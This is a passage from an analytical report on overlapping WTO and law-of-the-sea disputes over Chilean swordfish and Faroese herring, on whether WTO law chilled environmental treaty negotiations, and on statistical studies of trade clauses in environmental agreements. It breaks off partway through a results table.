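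The chamber in Hamburg would have begun with the conduct of the Spanish boats. ITLOS's *Case Concerning the Conservation and Sustainable Exploitation of Swordfish Stocks* (2000) lists both sides' questions. Chile asked whether the EC had met its duties to conserve swordfish on the high seas, to cooperate with Chile as the coastal state and to report its catches. It also asked whether the EC had challenged Chile's "sovereign right and duty" to make conservation rules and enforce them in its ports, and whether the EC had acted in good faith.

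The EC asked in return whether Decree 598 breached the freedom to fish on the high seas. It also objected to the Galapagos Agreement, a regional fisheries treaty that Chile had signed with Colombia, Ecuador and Peru in August 2000. Finally, it asked whether the chamber had jurisdiction over Chile's question about the ports.

The two tribunals would also have applied different law. The parties asked the chamber to decide "on the basis of the Convention" (UNCLOS), which left out the GATT. A WTO panel that took the cautious view of outside law would have used UNCLOS at most to interpret WTO rules.

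| The same facts | Before the WTO panel | Before the ITLOS chamber |
|---|---|---|
| Chile closes its ports to the fish | A trade restriction that Chile must justify | Enforcement of a conservation rule, if the chamber can hear the point at all |
| Spanish boats fish the high seas without following Chilean rules | Background that helps explain the ban | The main complaint against the EC |
| Ten years of talks produce no agreement | Evidence on whether the ban is arbitrary | Evidence on whether each side met its duty to cooperate |
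| Decree 598 covers the whole high seas | A wider trade ban | Possibly an unlawful attempt to regulate the high seas |

### How the judgments could have clashed

The most direct conflict between the two rulings would have been over why the negotiations failed. The WTO panel could have found that Chile had not negotiated seriously, while the chamber found that the EC had refused to cooperate.

Even so, Chile could have obeyed both judgments by opening its ports, because nothing in UNCLOS clearly orders a coastal state to turn away fish. This may be why Chile's lawyers wrote of a "right and duty". If the chamber had accepted a duty to keep the fish out and the panel had ordered Chile to let them in, Chile could not have obeyed both, which is a conflict even in the narrow sense. The reverse rulings would have been easier to handle. If the panel had excused the ban under Article XX and the chamber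 had found that Decree 598 breached the freedom to fish, Chile would have had to withdraw the decree, since Article XX permits trade restrictions but does not require them.

Several scholars thought that Chile might well lose before both tribunals. Myers, in *Trade Measures and the Environment*, argues that unilateral trade measures are likely to be illegal under both treaties. Stoll and Vöneky conclude that Chile's ban was unlawful under the law of the sea, because UNCLOS requires coastal and fishing states to cooperate without discrimination and the Galapagos Agreement gave the coastal states a veto over its rules. Their argument seems weak where it relies on the Galapagos Agreement, which came about nine years after the ban. Stoll and Vöneky also use the 1995 UN agreement on migratory fish stocks as a guide to when a state may refuse landings, although Chile had not signed it and the article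 they rely on expressly preserves states' sovereignty over their ports.

### Why neither tribunal had to wait

Chile argued that the WTO had no jurisdiction over the case because the law of the sea was the more specific law. But Article 23 of the WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding requires members to bring complaints about WTO rules to the WTO, and the Appellate Body later confirmed in *Mexico–Soft Drinks* that a panel may not decline to hear a case over which it has jurisdiction.

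UNCLOS has its own compulsory procedures, under which one party can take a dispute about the convention to a court or arbitrators without the other's consent. There are some exceptions, notably for a coastal state's rights over fish in its own zone. Article 282 gives priority to another binding procedure that the parties have agreed on, but only for disputes about UNCLOS itself, which the WTO does not decide. ITLOS took a similar view in 2001 in the *MOX Plant* case, Ireland's complaint about a British nuclear fuel plant. It held that rights under other treaties "have a separate existence" from rights under UNCLOS, even where the treaties cover the same ground.

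Chile also suggested that the EC had abused its rights by going to the WTO. Stoll and Vöneky reject this because UNCLOS doesn't restrict access to other tribunals for disputes about other treaties. By the same logic, the EC could not have stopped Chile from going to ITLOS. National courts often pause one of two overlapping cases, but usually when both involve the same claim. Here one claim was about the GATT and the other about UNCLOS. Stoll and Vöneky suggest that tribunals in this position use their control over timetables and expert evidence to avoid contradicting each other. That would have required goodwill from both tribunals.

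### The settlement, 2001 to 2010

Neither tribunal heard any argument on the merits. The two sides reached a provisional arrangement on 25 January 2001, about six weeks after the WTO had agreed to set up a panel. The terms appear in the WTO's *Chile* (2001):

- Four Chilean and four EC boats would join a research programme on the high seas from March 2001, with a limit of 1,000 tonnes a year for each group of four.
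- The EC boats could land fish at Arica, Iquique and Punta Arenas, but had to carry scientific observers and satellite tracking.
- Chile's minimum size for swordfish would not apply to them.
- The two governments would invite other fishing countries to talks, with the aim of concluding a wider arrangement in 2002.
- Both would suspend their cases, and either could revive them if the arrangement failed.

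Chile and the EC suspended the WTO case before anyone had appointed the panel's members. A WTO panel loses its authority if it stops work for more than twelve months, but a panel without members has arguably not begun work, so the limit arguably did not apply. In Hamburg, the chamber repeatedly postponed the date from which its deadlines would run, first to 2004 and eventually to 2010.

The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 3 June 2010* (2010) reproduces the permanent understanding that negotiators reached in October 2008. The understanding dropped the limits of four boats and 1,000 tonnes. Each side instead promised to hold its fishing at the present number of boats or at its historic maximum. The historic maximum is a loose limit for a fleet that used to be larger. EU boats that met the conditions could use Arica, Antofagasta and Punta Arenas, and neither side's boats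 had to observe a minimum size. The two governments promised to end the ITLOS case and not to revive the WTO case.

The chamber removed its case from the list on 16 December 2009, as ITLOS's *Case Concerning the Conservation and Sustainable Exploitation of Swordfish Stocks* (2009) records. The WTO case took longer to end. The two sides were still preparing a joint withdrawal in April 2010, according to *EU/Chile Agreement* on Parltrack, a site that tracks EU legislation. That June, the EU approved signing the understanding and agreed to apply it provisionally. But in April 2021 the Commission withdrew its proposal to formally conclude the understanding, so the EU seems never to have done so.

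### The Faroese herring dispute

A second fishing dispute went to both systems in 2013, this time with the EU in Chile's position. The Faroe Islands, a self-governing part of Denmark outside the EU, shared a herring stock with Iceland, Norway, Russia and the EU. The five set quotas together until the Faroes left the arrangement. In March 2013 the Faroes raised their quota by 145%, according to a question in the European Parliament (2014). In August the EU banned imports of herring and mackerel caught under Faroese control and restricted Faroese boats' access to its ports. Agence Europe's *WTO to decide on EU Faeroe Island herring war* reports that this was the first use of a 2012 regulation against countries that fish unsustainably.

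Denmark, acting for the Faroes, began an UNCLOS arbitration on the duty to seek agreement over shared stocks, and in November 2013 it also opened a WTO case. Matz-Lück notes in *The Faroe Islands' Response to EU Trade Restrictions on Atlanto-Scandian Herring* that no EU member state had brought a WTO complaint before. The Faroes relied on GATT Articles V and XI, as the EC had against Chile, and added Article I. In their request for consultations, as quoted in *The Faroe Islands Herring Dispute* (2013), they also based arguments on the UNCLOS rules on joint management.

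The Faroes challenged the same EU measures before both tribunals, whereas in the swordfish dispute each side had chosen the forum that suited it. The Faroes could have gained from winning in either. The rulings could still have conflicted, because a WTO panel might have accepted the import ban as a conservation measure while the arbitrators held that the EU had breached its duty to seek agreement.

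The WTO set up a panel in February 2014, after the EU had blocked the first request. The EU lifted its measures that August, and the two sides ended both cases the same week, according to the Government of the Faroe Islands' *Arbitral and WTO proceedings terminated*.

### Pressure to settle, or law left untested

The timing gives some support to the view that parallel cases push governments towards a bargain. Chile and the EC had talked for ten years without success, but settled within nine months of the first filing. Each faced a case it could lose, and the arrangement suspended both cases at once, so neither side had to suspend its own first. Under the arrangement, Chile got observers, vessel tracking and a catch limit, and the EC got access to Chilean ports.

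Chile and the EC also had other reasons to settle. The European Commission (2000) announced an offer on 30 November, before the WTO had set up its panel or ITLOS had formed its chamber. It contained the main elements of the eventual deal: scientific cooperation, a multilateral body to manage the stock and limited port access. Capdevila presents the offer as a response to environmental groups, which had criticised the Commission for giving in to Spain. Orellana points to the free trade agreement that the two sides were negotiating. They settled a separate dispute over Chile's alcohol taxes at the same time, and the EC's trade commissioner remarked, "now we have zero problems" (European Commission (2001)). With so few boats involved, a wider trade deal could easily have mattered more than either lawsuit. The Faroes had less to trade away, but they faced an economy that their prime minister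 put at more than 10,000 times the size of theirs. That difference might have led to a settlement even without a second tribunal.

Because Chile and the EC settled, neither tribunal ruled on whether a coastal state may use its ports to protect a stock that leaves its waters, or whether a fishing state's failure to cooperate under UNCLOS would help excuse a trade ban under the GATT. Auld observes in *Trade Measures to Prevent Illegal Fishing and the WTO* that both disputes exposed a potential conflict between trade rules and port closures against illegal fishing. This potential conflict became more important after a UN treaty took effect in 2016, requiring its parties to refuse port services to boats that have fished illegally.

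The swordfish may not have gained much either. Chile and the EC had hoped to conclude a wider arrangement in 2002, but in 2008 they were still referring to a "multilateral consultation". A WTO ruling against Chile could have been worse for the swordfish, though, because Chile might have had to open its ports without getting observers or catch limits in return.

Two settlements are weak evidence that parallel cases generally end in bargains. Even if only half of such cases settled, there would be a one-in-four chance that both of these did. Both disputes also concerned fish and involved the EU, and we can't know how either would have ended with one tribunal instead of two. The disputes do show that a government can face both systems at once and that neither system has to wait for the other.

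Chile and the EU each chose their own restrictions, and UNCLOS obliged neither to impose them, so neither dispute is the missing lawsuit against a ban that an environmental treaty requires. Both disputes reached the WTO panel stage but ended without a ruling, so a count of rulings alone would leave them out. Such a count could also leave out a complaint about a treaty-required ban, especially one that ended in consultations.

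## Negotiating histories: did WTO law weaken environmental treaties?

A count of WTO rulings also leaves out any trade ban that negotiators dropped from a draft treaty because they feared a lawsuit. The chilling effect is the hypothesis that this fear leads governments to adopt weaker environmental rules even when no one sues. Knox (2004) traces the fear of trade tribunals to the 1991 tuna ruling. According to the Wilson Center's *The WTO and MEAs*, by 2001 many environmentalists believed this chill existed, while many in business complained that governments wrote environmental treaties with too little regard for trade rules.

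The hypothesis is that beliefs about WTO law weakened the rules in environmental treaties. A weak treaty is not enough to prove this, since governments write weak treaties for many reasons. The beliefs could have had this effect even if they were mistaken. Stilwell and Tarasofsky (2001), in *Towards Coherent Environmental and Economic Governance*, blame uncertainty about how trade and environmental rules fit together. On their account, governments may avoid even measures they could defend, because they can't predict what a WTO panel would decide.

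### Three routes, and the records each would leave

Suppose Norland goes to a conference on a new solvent treaty and would like the parties to ban imports from outsiders.

Norland's trade ministry might delete the ban from the proposal before the talks begin because it expects to lose a WTO dispute over it. The ban would then not appear in the conference records, so evidence of this self-censorship would have to come from ministry files, memoirs or interviews.

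Alternatively, Norland might propose the ban and a solvent exporter might object that this would breach the GATT. The dispute would leave plenty of evidence, such as speeches, rival drafts, legal opinions and savings clauses. But the exporter wants to keep selling solvent and would probably have opposed the ban even if the GATT had never existed. The legal argument may have changed the outcome, or it may only have been a more respectable way for the exporter to defend its market.

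Alternatively, the treaty might include the ban, but Norland might enforce it timidly. Researchers could look for signs of timid enforcement in permit decisions, national laws and compliance reports, although a shortage of customs officers would leave much the same evidence.

The most convincing evidence that WTO law weakened a treaty would be a government that wanted a measure, had no commercial reason to oppose it, and gave it up on legal advice. Zelli (2011), in *Regime Conflicts and Their Management in Global Environmental Governance*, notes that researchers can often trace debates about overlapping rules through the records of working groups and committees, but warns that many other factors can explain how a treaty develops. The records show who argued what, but not what the same governments would have agreed if the WTO had not existed. Zelli (2006), in *The World Trade Organization*,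 hopes that counterfactual studies will help by estimating how well a treaty would have worked without the rules it conflicts with. Such studies could make guesses about what delegates would have done more disciplined, but they would still depend on those guesses.

### Eckersley's case for a chill

The political scientist Robyn Eckersley has made the fullest case that WTO law has had a chilling effect on environmental treaties. In *The Big Chill* (2004), she concludes that WTO agreements limit the scope and operation of these treaties, "albeit mostly in subtle rather than direct ways". She had set out much of the evidence in a 2003 conference paper.

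That paper starts from an imbalance in the burden of proof. Governments that want a trade restriction have to show its compatibility with WTO law, in disputes and, increasingly, while negotiating environmental treaties. Trade negotiators do not have to show that a new trade agreement is compatible with, for example, the climate convention. WTO officials could attend environmental treaty meetings just by expressing interest, while WTO members regularly kept treaty secretariats out of WTO meetings. Compatibility with WTO law is also hard to show in advance, because a government must prove that its ban is necessary and restricts trade as little as possible, and that depends on the facts of a dispute that hasn't happened yet.

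Eckersley builds on *The WTO and the undermining of global environmental governance* (Conca 2008, first published in 2000) by Ken Conca, another political scientist. She cites his predictions that governments feeling vulnerable to a WTO challenge will apply their existing treaties in a "cool", cautious way, and that negotiators of new treaties will increasingly censor themselves.

Eckersley also interviewed WTO and UNEP officials in May 2002. A UNEP officer recalled that several governments in the Cartagena talks kept arguing that WTO law stood in the way of progress. This is evidence that opponents of trade restrictions relied on WTO law, but not that negotiators censored themselves, because the officer was describing countries that argued openly, and Eckersley quotes no negotiator who admits to dropping a proposal. Her examples of disrupted negotiations are the Cartagena Protocol and the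 Stockholm Convention on persistent organic pollutants, which are toxic chemicals that break down slowly and build up in living things.

### Cartagena: what the exporters won

The talks on the Cartagena Protocol took about five years and collapsed in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999. Eckersley attributes the collapse to disagreement over how the protocol would relate to WTO rules. The main opponents of tight controls were the Miami Group (the United States, Canada, Australia, Argentina, Chile and Uruguay), all major exporters of farm or biotechnology products. They wanted a savings clause to protect their WTO rights.

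The Miami Group also wanted to exempt bulk grain from the protocol's strict approval procedure, which could have delayed shipments worth billions of dollars. This demand contributed at least as much to the collapse of the talks as the savings clause did, and the exporters had a commercial reason for it that did not depend on WTO law.

Governments agreed on the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety in Montreal in January 2000. The exporters got most of what they wanted on grain, which goes through a simpler procedure, but much less on the legal points. Their savings clause, meant to preserve rights under existing agreements, went into the preamble, where the next paragraph largely cancels it. The right to refuse an organism on uncertain evidence stayed in the binding text, without the duty to review such decisions that the WTO's food safety agreement imposes. If fear of WTO law had decided the outcome,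 the importing countries would probably have given way on precaution and the savings clause and held firm on grain.

WTO law may still have affected the negotiations. If the talks had failed for good, importing countries would have had to defend their controls under WTO rules alone. They therefore needed an agreement more than the exporters did, and may have accepted weaker terms to get one. Eckersley quotes the legal scholar Hutchison, who thought the protocol "may be too self-conscious of its relationship with international trade law" and that this ruled out a more radical version of the precautionary principle. That is possible, but the Miami Group had ample commercial reason to block a more radical version anyway.

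The exporters' demand for a savings clause also counts slightly against the hypothesis. If they had been sure WTO law would prevail, they probably would not have spent years negotiating for a clause to confirm it. The Miami Group apparently feared that the protocol would weaken its WTO rights, so the legal uncertainty worried both sides.

WTO law mostly gave the exporters legal language to argue for an interest they already had. It may have improved their terms somewhat, but nobody can measure how much from the records of the talks.

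### Montreal: negotiators who asked first

The Montreal Protocol is the clearest case of negotiators taking legal advice before adopting a trade ban. In February 1987, seven months before governments adopted the protocol, a sub-group on trade met in Vienna to consider whether restricting trade with non-parties would be compatible with the GATT. According to UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987), the sub-group provisionally concluded that it would be, provided the drafters clearly demonstrated that the measures were not arbitrary or unjustifiable. Zelli reports that the legal experts saw no need to change the draft, because they thought the general exceptions and the law of treaties would prevent a conflict. The negotiators then adopted the bans.

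The condition closely resembles the chapeau of Article XX, and the final text exempts non-parties that fully comply with the protocol's controls. Legal advice may have encouraged that exemption. If so, trade law changed the form of the ban without weakening it much, because trade with a country that has stopped making CFCs does not harm the ozone layer.

The negotiators did postpone one restriction, on goods made with ozone-depleting chemicals but not containing them. According to Zelli, they did so because such a ban would have been hard to apply and might have put off potential signatories. Some negotiators later said that avoiding a clash with the GATT was not their main motive. They may not be the best judges of their own motives, but the ban would indeed have been hard to apply.

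The parties again declined to act in 1993, two years after the first tuna ruling, so fear of trade law is a more plausible motive for that decision than for the one in 1987. But the practical difficulty remained. Either reason would have been enough by itself, so the records cannot show which one moved the delegates.

The 1987 advice also came when the legal risk was lower, because no GATT panel had yet ruled on the tuna-dolphin dispute and losing governments could still block panel reports. Zelli finds that concern about compatibility grew later, and that the WTO secretariat clearly opposed the protocol's trade restrictions because it feared they would become a model for other treaties. If that opposition had been effective, governments should have stopped writing such bans into treaties after 1995.

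Governments did not entirely stop adopting trade bans in environmental treaties after the WTO was created. The parties to the Basel Convention adopted their ban on waste exports from rich to poorer countries in the WTO's first year. In 2016, when the Appellate Body was still hearing cases, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed in the Kigali Amendment to ban trade in HFCs with non-parties from 2033. Both were amendments, and extending a ban that a treaty already contains is easier than persuading governments to write a new one. Even so, the two amendments are hard to reconcile with the claim that WTO law strongly deterred negotiators from adopting trade bans.

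According to its publisher, Routledge, a study of the Montreal Protocol's trade provisions concluded that they contributed significantly to attracting signatories and limiting ozone depletion. If negotiators had dropped the trade bans in 1987 for fear of violating the GATT, the damage could have been large, and no court record would have shown it.

### Stockholm and Minamata: certificates instead of bans

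The evidence for a chill in the Stockholm talks on persistent pollutants is much thinner. Stilwell and Tarasofsky write that concerns about chilling hampered the talks, and Eckersley adds in a footnote that debate over WTO rules disrupted them. Each makes the point in one sentence and names no clause that delegates gave up. The two statements aren't fully independent, since both works draw on the same discussion paper by the environmental group WWF.

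The finished convention restricts trade. A party may import or export the listed chemicals only for limited purposes, such as safe disposal or a permitted use. It may export them to a non-party only if that country certifies each year how it will use them and commits to protecting health and the environment. The preamble describes trade and environmental agreements as "mutually supportive", but the convention has no savings clause that favours the WTO. *An Analysis of Potential Conflicts Between the Stockholm Convention and Its Parties' WTO Obligations*, a law journal comment, still found that the controls might affect trade commitments, so some legal risk remained.

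These rules are softer than the Montreal Protocol's ban. Negotiators' fear of conflict with WTO law could explain the difference, but so could the market for the chemicals. The convention began with twelve pollutants, including DDT and PCBs, which most rich countries had already stopped using. No large industry was likely to move to a non-party to make them, so the parties had less need to ban trade with outsiders. According to the Wilson Center, the chemical industry supported the convention because it preferred one set of global rules to many national ones. Few companies therefore had reason to use WTO law to argue for weaker rules.

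The 2013 Minamata Convention on mercury follows a similar pattern. A party may export mercury to a non-party only if that country consents in writing and certifies that it has protective measures in place and will use the mercury for a permitted purpose. A party that imports mercury from a non-party normally needs a certificate that the mercury did not come from a forbidden source, such as a new mine. The convention also bans the manufacture, import and export of certain products, including some batteries and lamps, after a phase-out date, whether or not the trading partner is a party.

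Minamata's preamble also contains nearly the same three paragraphs as Cartagena's, which say that the agreements are mutually supportive, that existing rights are unaffected, and that this creates no hierarchy. Governments had used this wording in a 1998 convention on trade in hazardous chemicals before they used it in Cartagena. By 2013 it was standard text that delegates could copy without settling anything. It clearly shows the influence of WTO law on the text of an environmental treaty, but it is only weak evidence that the law changed any of the treaty's duties.

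The dates fit the hypothesis that WTO law weakened environmental treaties. In 1987 and 1989, before the WTO existed, drafters wrote near-total bans on trade with non-parties, but in 2001 and 2013 they allowed such trade with a certificate. A careful lawyer would also have recommended certificates after the shrimp case, in which the Appellate Body objected to a rule that shut out properly caught shrimp because of the exporting country's status. Certificates keep out dangerous shipments but put less pressure on countries to join, since a non-party that meets the conditions can keep trading.

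However, a ban on trade with non-parties would also have been awkward for mercury because, in 2013, dentists and some factories still used it lawfully, and governments wanted to control the supply without cutting it off. The final texts are consistent with both explanations. To tell them apart, a researcher would need early drafts with a stricter clause and a record of who removed it and why.

### Climate and plastics: restrictions that stayed out

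Zelli's main example of a chill is the climate regime. The 1992 climate convention borrowed some of the chapeau's wording, stating that measures against climate change "should not constitute a means of arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination". The 1997 Kyoto Protocol listed policies that rich countries could adopt to cut emissions and called on them to minimise the harm to international trade. These provisions were imprecise and non-binding, and the protocol, unlike the ozone treaties, did not restrict trade in the goods responsible for the problem. Zelli describes the record as one of "stagnation, if not downright deference" to the WTO.

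The treaties' wording clearly defers to trade rules, and did so before the WTO existed, but the effect of that deference is less clear. Restricting CFCs affected a few dozen factories and the makers of refrigerators and aerosols, while almost every traded product involves greenhouse gas emissions. Governments that would not accept binding domestic policies were unlikely to accept trade bans to enforce them, regardless of GATT rules. Zelli points to long-standing differences between groups of countries over trade restrictions, and a group that expects to lose exports would object with or without a legal argument.

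The plastics talks began in 2022, and sessions in Busan in December 2024 and Geneva in August 2025 both ended without a treaty. By then negotiators had not agreed on a clause on trade with non-parties, so there is no final text to compare with earlier ambitions. They disagreed most stubbornly over limits on plastic production, the strongest measure proposed, which many governments wanted and major oil and petrochemical producers blocked. WTO law has little to do with that dispute, because a country that caps its own output of plastic is not restricting imports or exports.

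If the other governments went ahead without the producers, large plastic exporters would be outside the treaty, and trade with non-parties would matter a great deal. Members would have the same reason to restrict that trade as the ozone negotiators had in 1987, and the outsiders would have much more at stake. WTO law would then be most likely to change the outcome, because the treaty's supporters could no longer say that objections came only from countries trying to wreck it.

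### Do governments apply existing treaties timidly?

Eckersley expected the chill to reach treaties already in force. In May 2003 the United States began its WTO case against Europe's delays in approving genetically modified crops. Although the case did not challenge the Cartagena Protocol, Eckersley predicted that it would have an "extremely chastening effect" on the protocol's parties, which would have to assess American products with US trade officials watching.

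Countries kept joining the protocol even though the United States won its case in 2006. It had 56 ratifications in August 2003 and has 173 parties now. Eckersley herself mentions that Zambia, a poor country, was bold enough to refuse genetically modified American food aid. But ratifying is much easier than refusing a shipment, and a list of parties would not show whether a government had joined and then let in every American cargo to avoid trouble.

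CITES offers better evidence because its parties do impose trade sanctions. In 1992 they suspended all trade with Italy in the wildlife that the treaty covers, which was key to getting Italy to comply, according to the Wilson Center. Similar action against Thailand, El Salvador and Equatorial Guinea also worked. The parties acted against Italy a year after the first tuna ruling, when alarm about trade law was at its height. The sanctions were open to legal challenge because they rest on recommendations rather than explicit treaty duties. But the targets were parties to CITES, which are less likely to sue than outsiders, and the trade was fairly small. These cases show that fear of trade law does not always make governments cautious, but they don't show how governments would act if a large exporter outside the treaty might retaliate.

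Zelli sees a gap in the research on how far WTO law encourages countries to neglect their environmental duties. He adds that nobody has a convincing reason to assume it has no influence at all. This is fair, but it does not settle who bears the burden of proof, and a hypothesis that remains open mainly because evidence is missing should not get much weight.

### The critics and the shrimp rulings

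The best-known reply to the environmentalists concerns the law itself. DeSombre and Barkin (2002), in *Turtles and Trade*, compare the two 1998 rulings against the American shrimp ban with the 2001 ruling that upheld the revised version. They conclude that the WTO accepts environmental trade restrictions, even unilateral ones, if the country applies them fairly and without discrimination, also tries to address the problem cooperatively, and can show signs that the restrictions are effective. They think environmentalists should find these conditions unobjectionable and would achieve more by working with the WTO than by reflexively opposing it.

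If they are right, a negotiator who drops a reasonable trade ban for fear of violating WTO law has misread that law. A treaty ban should also be easier to defend at the WTO than the American shrimp ban was, since governments have already cooperated to write it.

Eckersley agrees that the 2001 ruling was generous but denies that it settled the matter, because WTO members can still challenge a treaty's trade measures and the defending government still carries the burden of proof. She thought judges might retreat if members kept refusing to exempt environmental treaties by agreement, and that the United States, which had stayed out of several major treaties, might sue over measures taken under them. More than twenty years later, the literature still reports no ruling against a treaty-required measure, and the palm oil panel was willing to accept the EU's environmental aims. Her predictions about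 lawsuits have done poorly, but her point about the burden of proof has held up better, because governments have had to defend themselves at length even in cases they eventually won.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. DeSombre and Barkin describe what the law permits, while a chilling effect depends on what negotiators believe it permits. They observe that the 1998 rulings attracted widespread attention and that the 2001 ruling went "almost entirely unnoticed". If so, negotiators could easily have kept fearing a challenge after the law no longer justified it, at least in environment ministries that did not follow trade cases. But the trade lawyers in national delegations would have known about the 2001 ruling, and they were the people most likely to be asked whether a ban would survive a WTO challenge. If fear of losing held negotiators back, trade clauses should have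 become stronger after 2001, but the few treaties here differ too much in subject and membership to show whether they did.

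## Statistical studies of trade clauses in environmental treaties

The negotiating records cover only a handful of treaties, which scholars chose because governments had argued over trade in them. Governments have signed more than 2,000 environmental agreements since 1945. Statistics on all of them can show how typical the disputed treaties are. They can also show whether trade clauses became rarer after the WTO opened in 1995, as we would expect if fear of WTO law kept governments from including them.

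### 2,097 agreements and 48 types of clause

*Environmental agreements as clubs* (Morin, Brandi and Schwab, 2023) uses the largest dataset, which covers 2,097 binding agreements that two or more states concluded between 1945 and 2015, mainly to protect nature or manage natural resources. Trained coders read every text and looked for 48 types of clause that might affect trade. Of these, 28 restrict trade or economic activity, such as import bans and fishing limits. The other 20 encourage trade, such as promises of access to natural resources.

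To check reliability, a different coder reread a tenth of the agreements. The two readings matched with a Cohen's kappa of 0.784, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Researchers usually call that level "substantial".

The coders found at least one trade-related clause in 1,279 agreements, or 61%. An earlier estimate had counted just over 20 agreements. Most of the difference probably comes from how broadly the coders defined "trade-related". The most common clause, found in 618 agreements, limits the extraction of a natural resource. A fishing quota, for example, needs no exception from the GATT's rule against import and export restrictions, because it limits the catch rather than trade in fish.

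Clauses that regulate trade with non-parties, the kind most likely to provoke a WTO complaint, are much rarer. An appendix to *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic*, a conference paper based on the same coding, counts 23 agreements that regulate imports from non-parties and 32 that regulate exports to them. Even if no agreement does both, together they make up under 3% of the total. These numbers are close to the older counts of about 20 and almost 30 environmental treaties with trade measures.

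### Did trade clauses become rarer after 1995?

Morin and colleagues report that the share of agreements with a trade clause has stayed fairly constant for five decades, at around 60%. They suggest that scholars, including Eckersley, may have overestimated the chilling effect of WTO law on such clauses.

However, the 60% figure for 2010 covers every agreement signed since 1945, so it responds slowly to changes in new agreements. For example, if two thirds of the agreements predate 1995 and 62% of those have a trade clause, the share among later agreements could fall to 50% and the cumulative share would still be around 60% (58%). Morin and colleagues also plot the average number of clauses in each year's new agreements, which is a better guide, but they describe no test for a break in 1995.

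The 61% share also combines clauses that a chill should affect in opposite ways. A negotiator worried about WTO rules would drop an import ban and add a promise to respect those rules. The agreement would still count toward the 61%, because a reference to the WTO counts as a trade-related clause. According to the conference paper's appendix, only 31 agreements contain such references. Kim and Morin (2021) also recorded which environmental agreements refer to trade institutions, and dating those references would show whether they became more common after 1995.

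Morin and colleagues try to account for strictness with an index that gives each type of clause a weight from 1 to 4. The weights are coarse. An outright import ban and a requirement for an import permit both score 3, and any regulation of exports to non-parties scores 4, so replacing a ban on those exports with a certificate requirement would not change the score. The 2013 Minamata Convention on mercury ranks among the most restrictive agreements in the dataset, alongside the Basel Convention, although it lets parties sell mercury to non-parties that provide a certificate. Its rank could mean that treaties still included strong trade clauses after the WTO was created, or that a treaty scores higher on the index for having many kinds of clause.

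Another problem is that 74% of the agreements with a trade clause are bilateral. Two neighbours settling fishing rights or plant inspections have little reason to worry about a WTO complaint, so their agreements are weak evidence about whether WTO law deters anyone. Only 129 agreements in the dataset have more than about thirty parties, and 55% of those have a trade clause.

The constant share is good evidence that negotiators kept writing about trade in environmental agreements. It is weak evidence against the narrower claim that they gave up bans on trade with countries outside the agreement, and counts of signed texts miss any clause that negotiators deleted from a draft.

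Morin and colleagues also note the lack of American complaints about treaties such as the Basel Convention. They infer that environmental treaties enjoy "some political – if not legal – immunity", since a complaint would be highly controversial and might backfire. This is plausible, but they infer it from the same lack of complaints that it is meant to explain.

### Trade between members and trade with outsiders

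Researchers can use the same dataset to test whether trade clauses change trade. Suppose Norland shares an environmental agreement with Sudland but not with Estland. If the agreement favours its members, Norland's trade with Sudland should grow relative to its trade with Estland after the agreement takes effect.

Morin and colleagues made this comparison for more than 150 countries from 1984 to 2017, using yearly exports of goods and the 1,539 agreements that had entered into force. For each pair of countries they added up the scores of all the agreements that the two shared, and estimated:

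exports = exp(a × liberalizing score + b × restrictive score + c × number of agreements + d × length of agreements + e × trade agreement + fixed effects)

The fixed effects are separate constants that control for other influences on trade. One set covers everything permanent about a pair of countries, such as distance. Another covers everything that affects a single exporter or importer in a given year, such as a recession. The estimates therefore reflect how trade within a pair changes as the two countries' shared agreements change.

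Each additional agreement goes with about 1% more trade between its parties, relative to trade with outsiders. Each point on the liberalizing score goes with another 0.4%. The estimate for the restrictive score is zero to three decimal places. Morin and colleagues had expected restrictive clauses to favour trade between members too, because outsiders would face even tougher rules, but the data did not support this.

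These small percentages add up for countries that share many agreements. Italy and Sweden shared 67 in 2017, with a combined liberalizing score of 120. Multiplying these figures by the estimated coefficients gives 0.67 for the number of agreements and 0.48 for the score. The length of the texts, which is associated with less trade, subtracts 0.51. The total is 0.64, and exp(0.64) is about 1.9, so the model predicts 90% more trade than if the two countries shared no agreements. Morin and colleagues call this an upper bound. For the average pair of countries, the figure is about 16%.

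I doubt that environmental agreements caused anything like 90%. The study counts an EU agreement as shared by all EU members, and a new member acquires these agreements when it joins. Sweden therefore gained many shared agreements with Italy at about the same time as it entered the EU's single market. Morin and colleagues added a measure of how deep each pair's trade agreements are, and the estimate for liberalizing clauses barely changed. But they concede that they cannot rule out reverse causation, in which governments sign an agreement because they expect to trade more. One of the most liberalizing agreements in the dataset is a 1998 treaty on energy integration between Argentina and Bolivia, and two governments would be unlikely to sign such a treaty unless they already planned to trade energy.

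Some of the estimates also depend on the method. An earlier draft, *Trade Effects of Environmental Agreements*, found that sharing at least one environmental agreement was associated with roughly 12% less trade, and having an ordinary trade agreement with more. The published version uses the number of agreements instead of whether there is at least one, and a different estimator. It finds that environmental agreements are associated with slightly more trade, and trade agreements with no significant change. Both versions find a benefit from liberalizing clauses and none from restrictive clauses.

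The zero estimate for restrictive clauses does not show that trade bans fail, because the study measures a country's total exports of goods. Even a complete ban on trading CFCs or hazardous waste with countries outside the treaty would barely change that total. A test on fish and farm products alone found no significant effect, though it used less data. The zero estimate is also consistent with Eckersley's suspicion that governments enforce existing bans timidly, but the small market for the banned goods could explain it equally well.

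### Do restrictive treaties grow faster?

In *Using trade provisions to make environmental agreements more dynamic*, Morin, Laurens and colleagues (2025) asked whether trade clauses help a treaty develop after governments have signed it. They studied 647 treaties, excluding bilateral ones, and counted each treaty's amendments up to 2015 and the countries that joined after it took effect. The average treaty had 0.8 amendments and gained about eight members.

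A trade clause could help in two ways. In member countries, it may enrich companies that sell cleaner products, which then lobby for stricter rules. Some firms that had opposed the Montreal Protocol developed profitable substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, and by the early 1990s they wanted the protocol strengthened. In non-member countries, companies that lose customers may press their governments to join. When members of the Atlantic tuna convention restricted imports of tuna caught by ships from non-member countries, Belize, Honduras, Panama and others reformed their fisheries and became members.

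The table shows the percentage increase in amendments and accessions associated with each additional restrictive clause, calculated from the conference paper's coefficients. Every row controls for the treaty's length and age.

| Also controlling for | More amendments | More accessions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 23% | 15% |
| Subject of the treaty | 15% | 12% |
| Combined economic size of the original members | 17% | 10% |
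| Number of original members | 13% | 4% |

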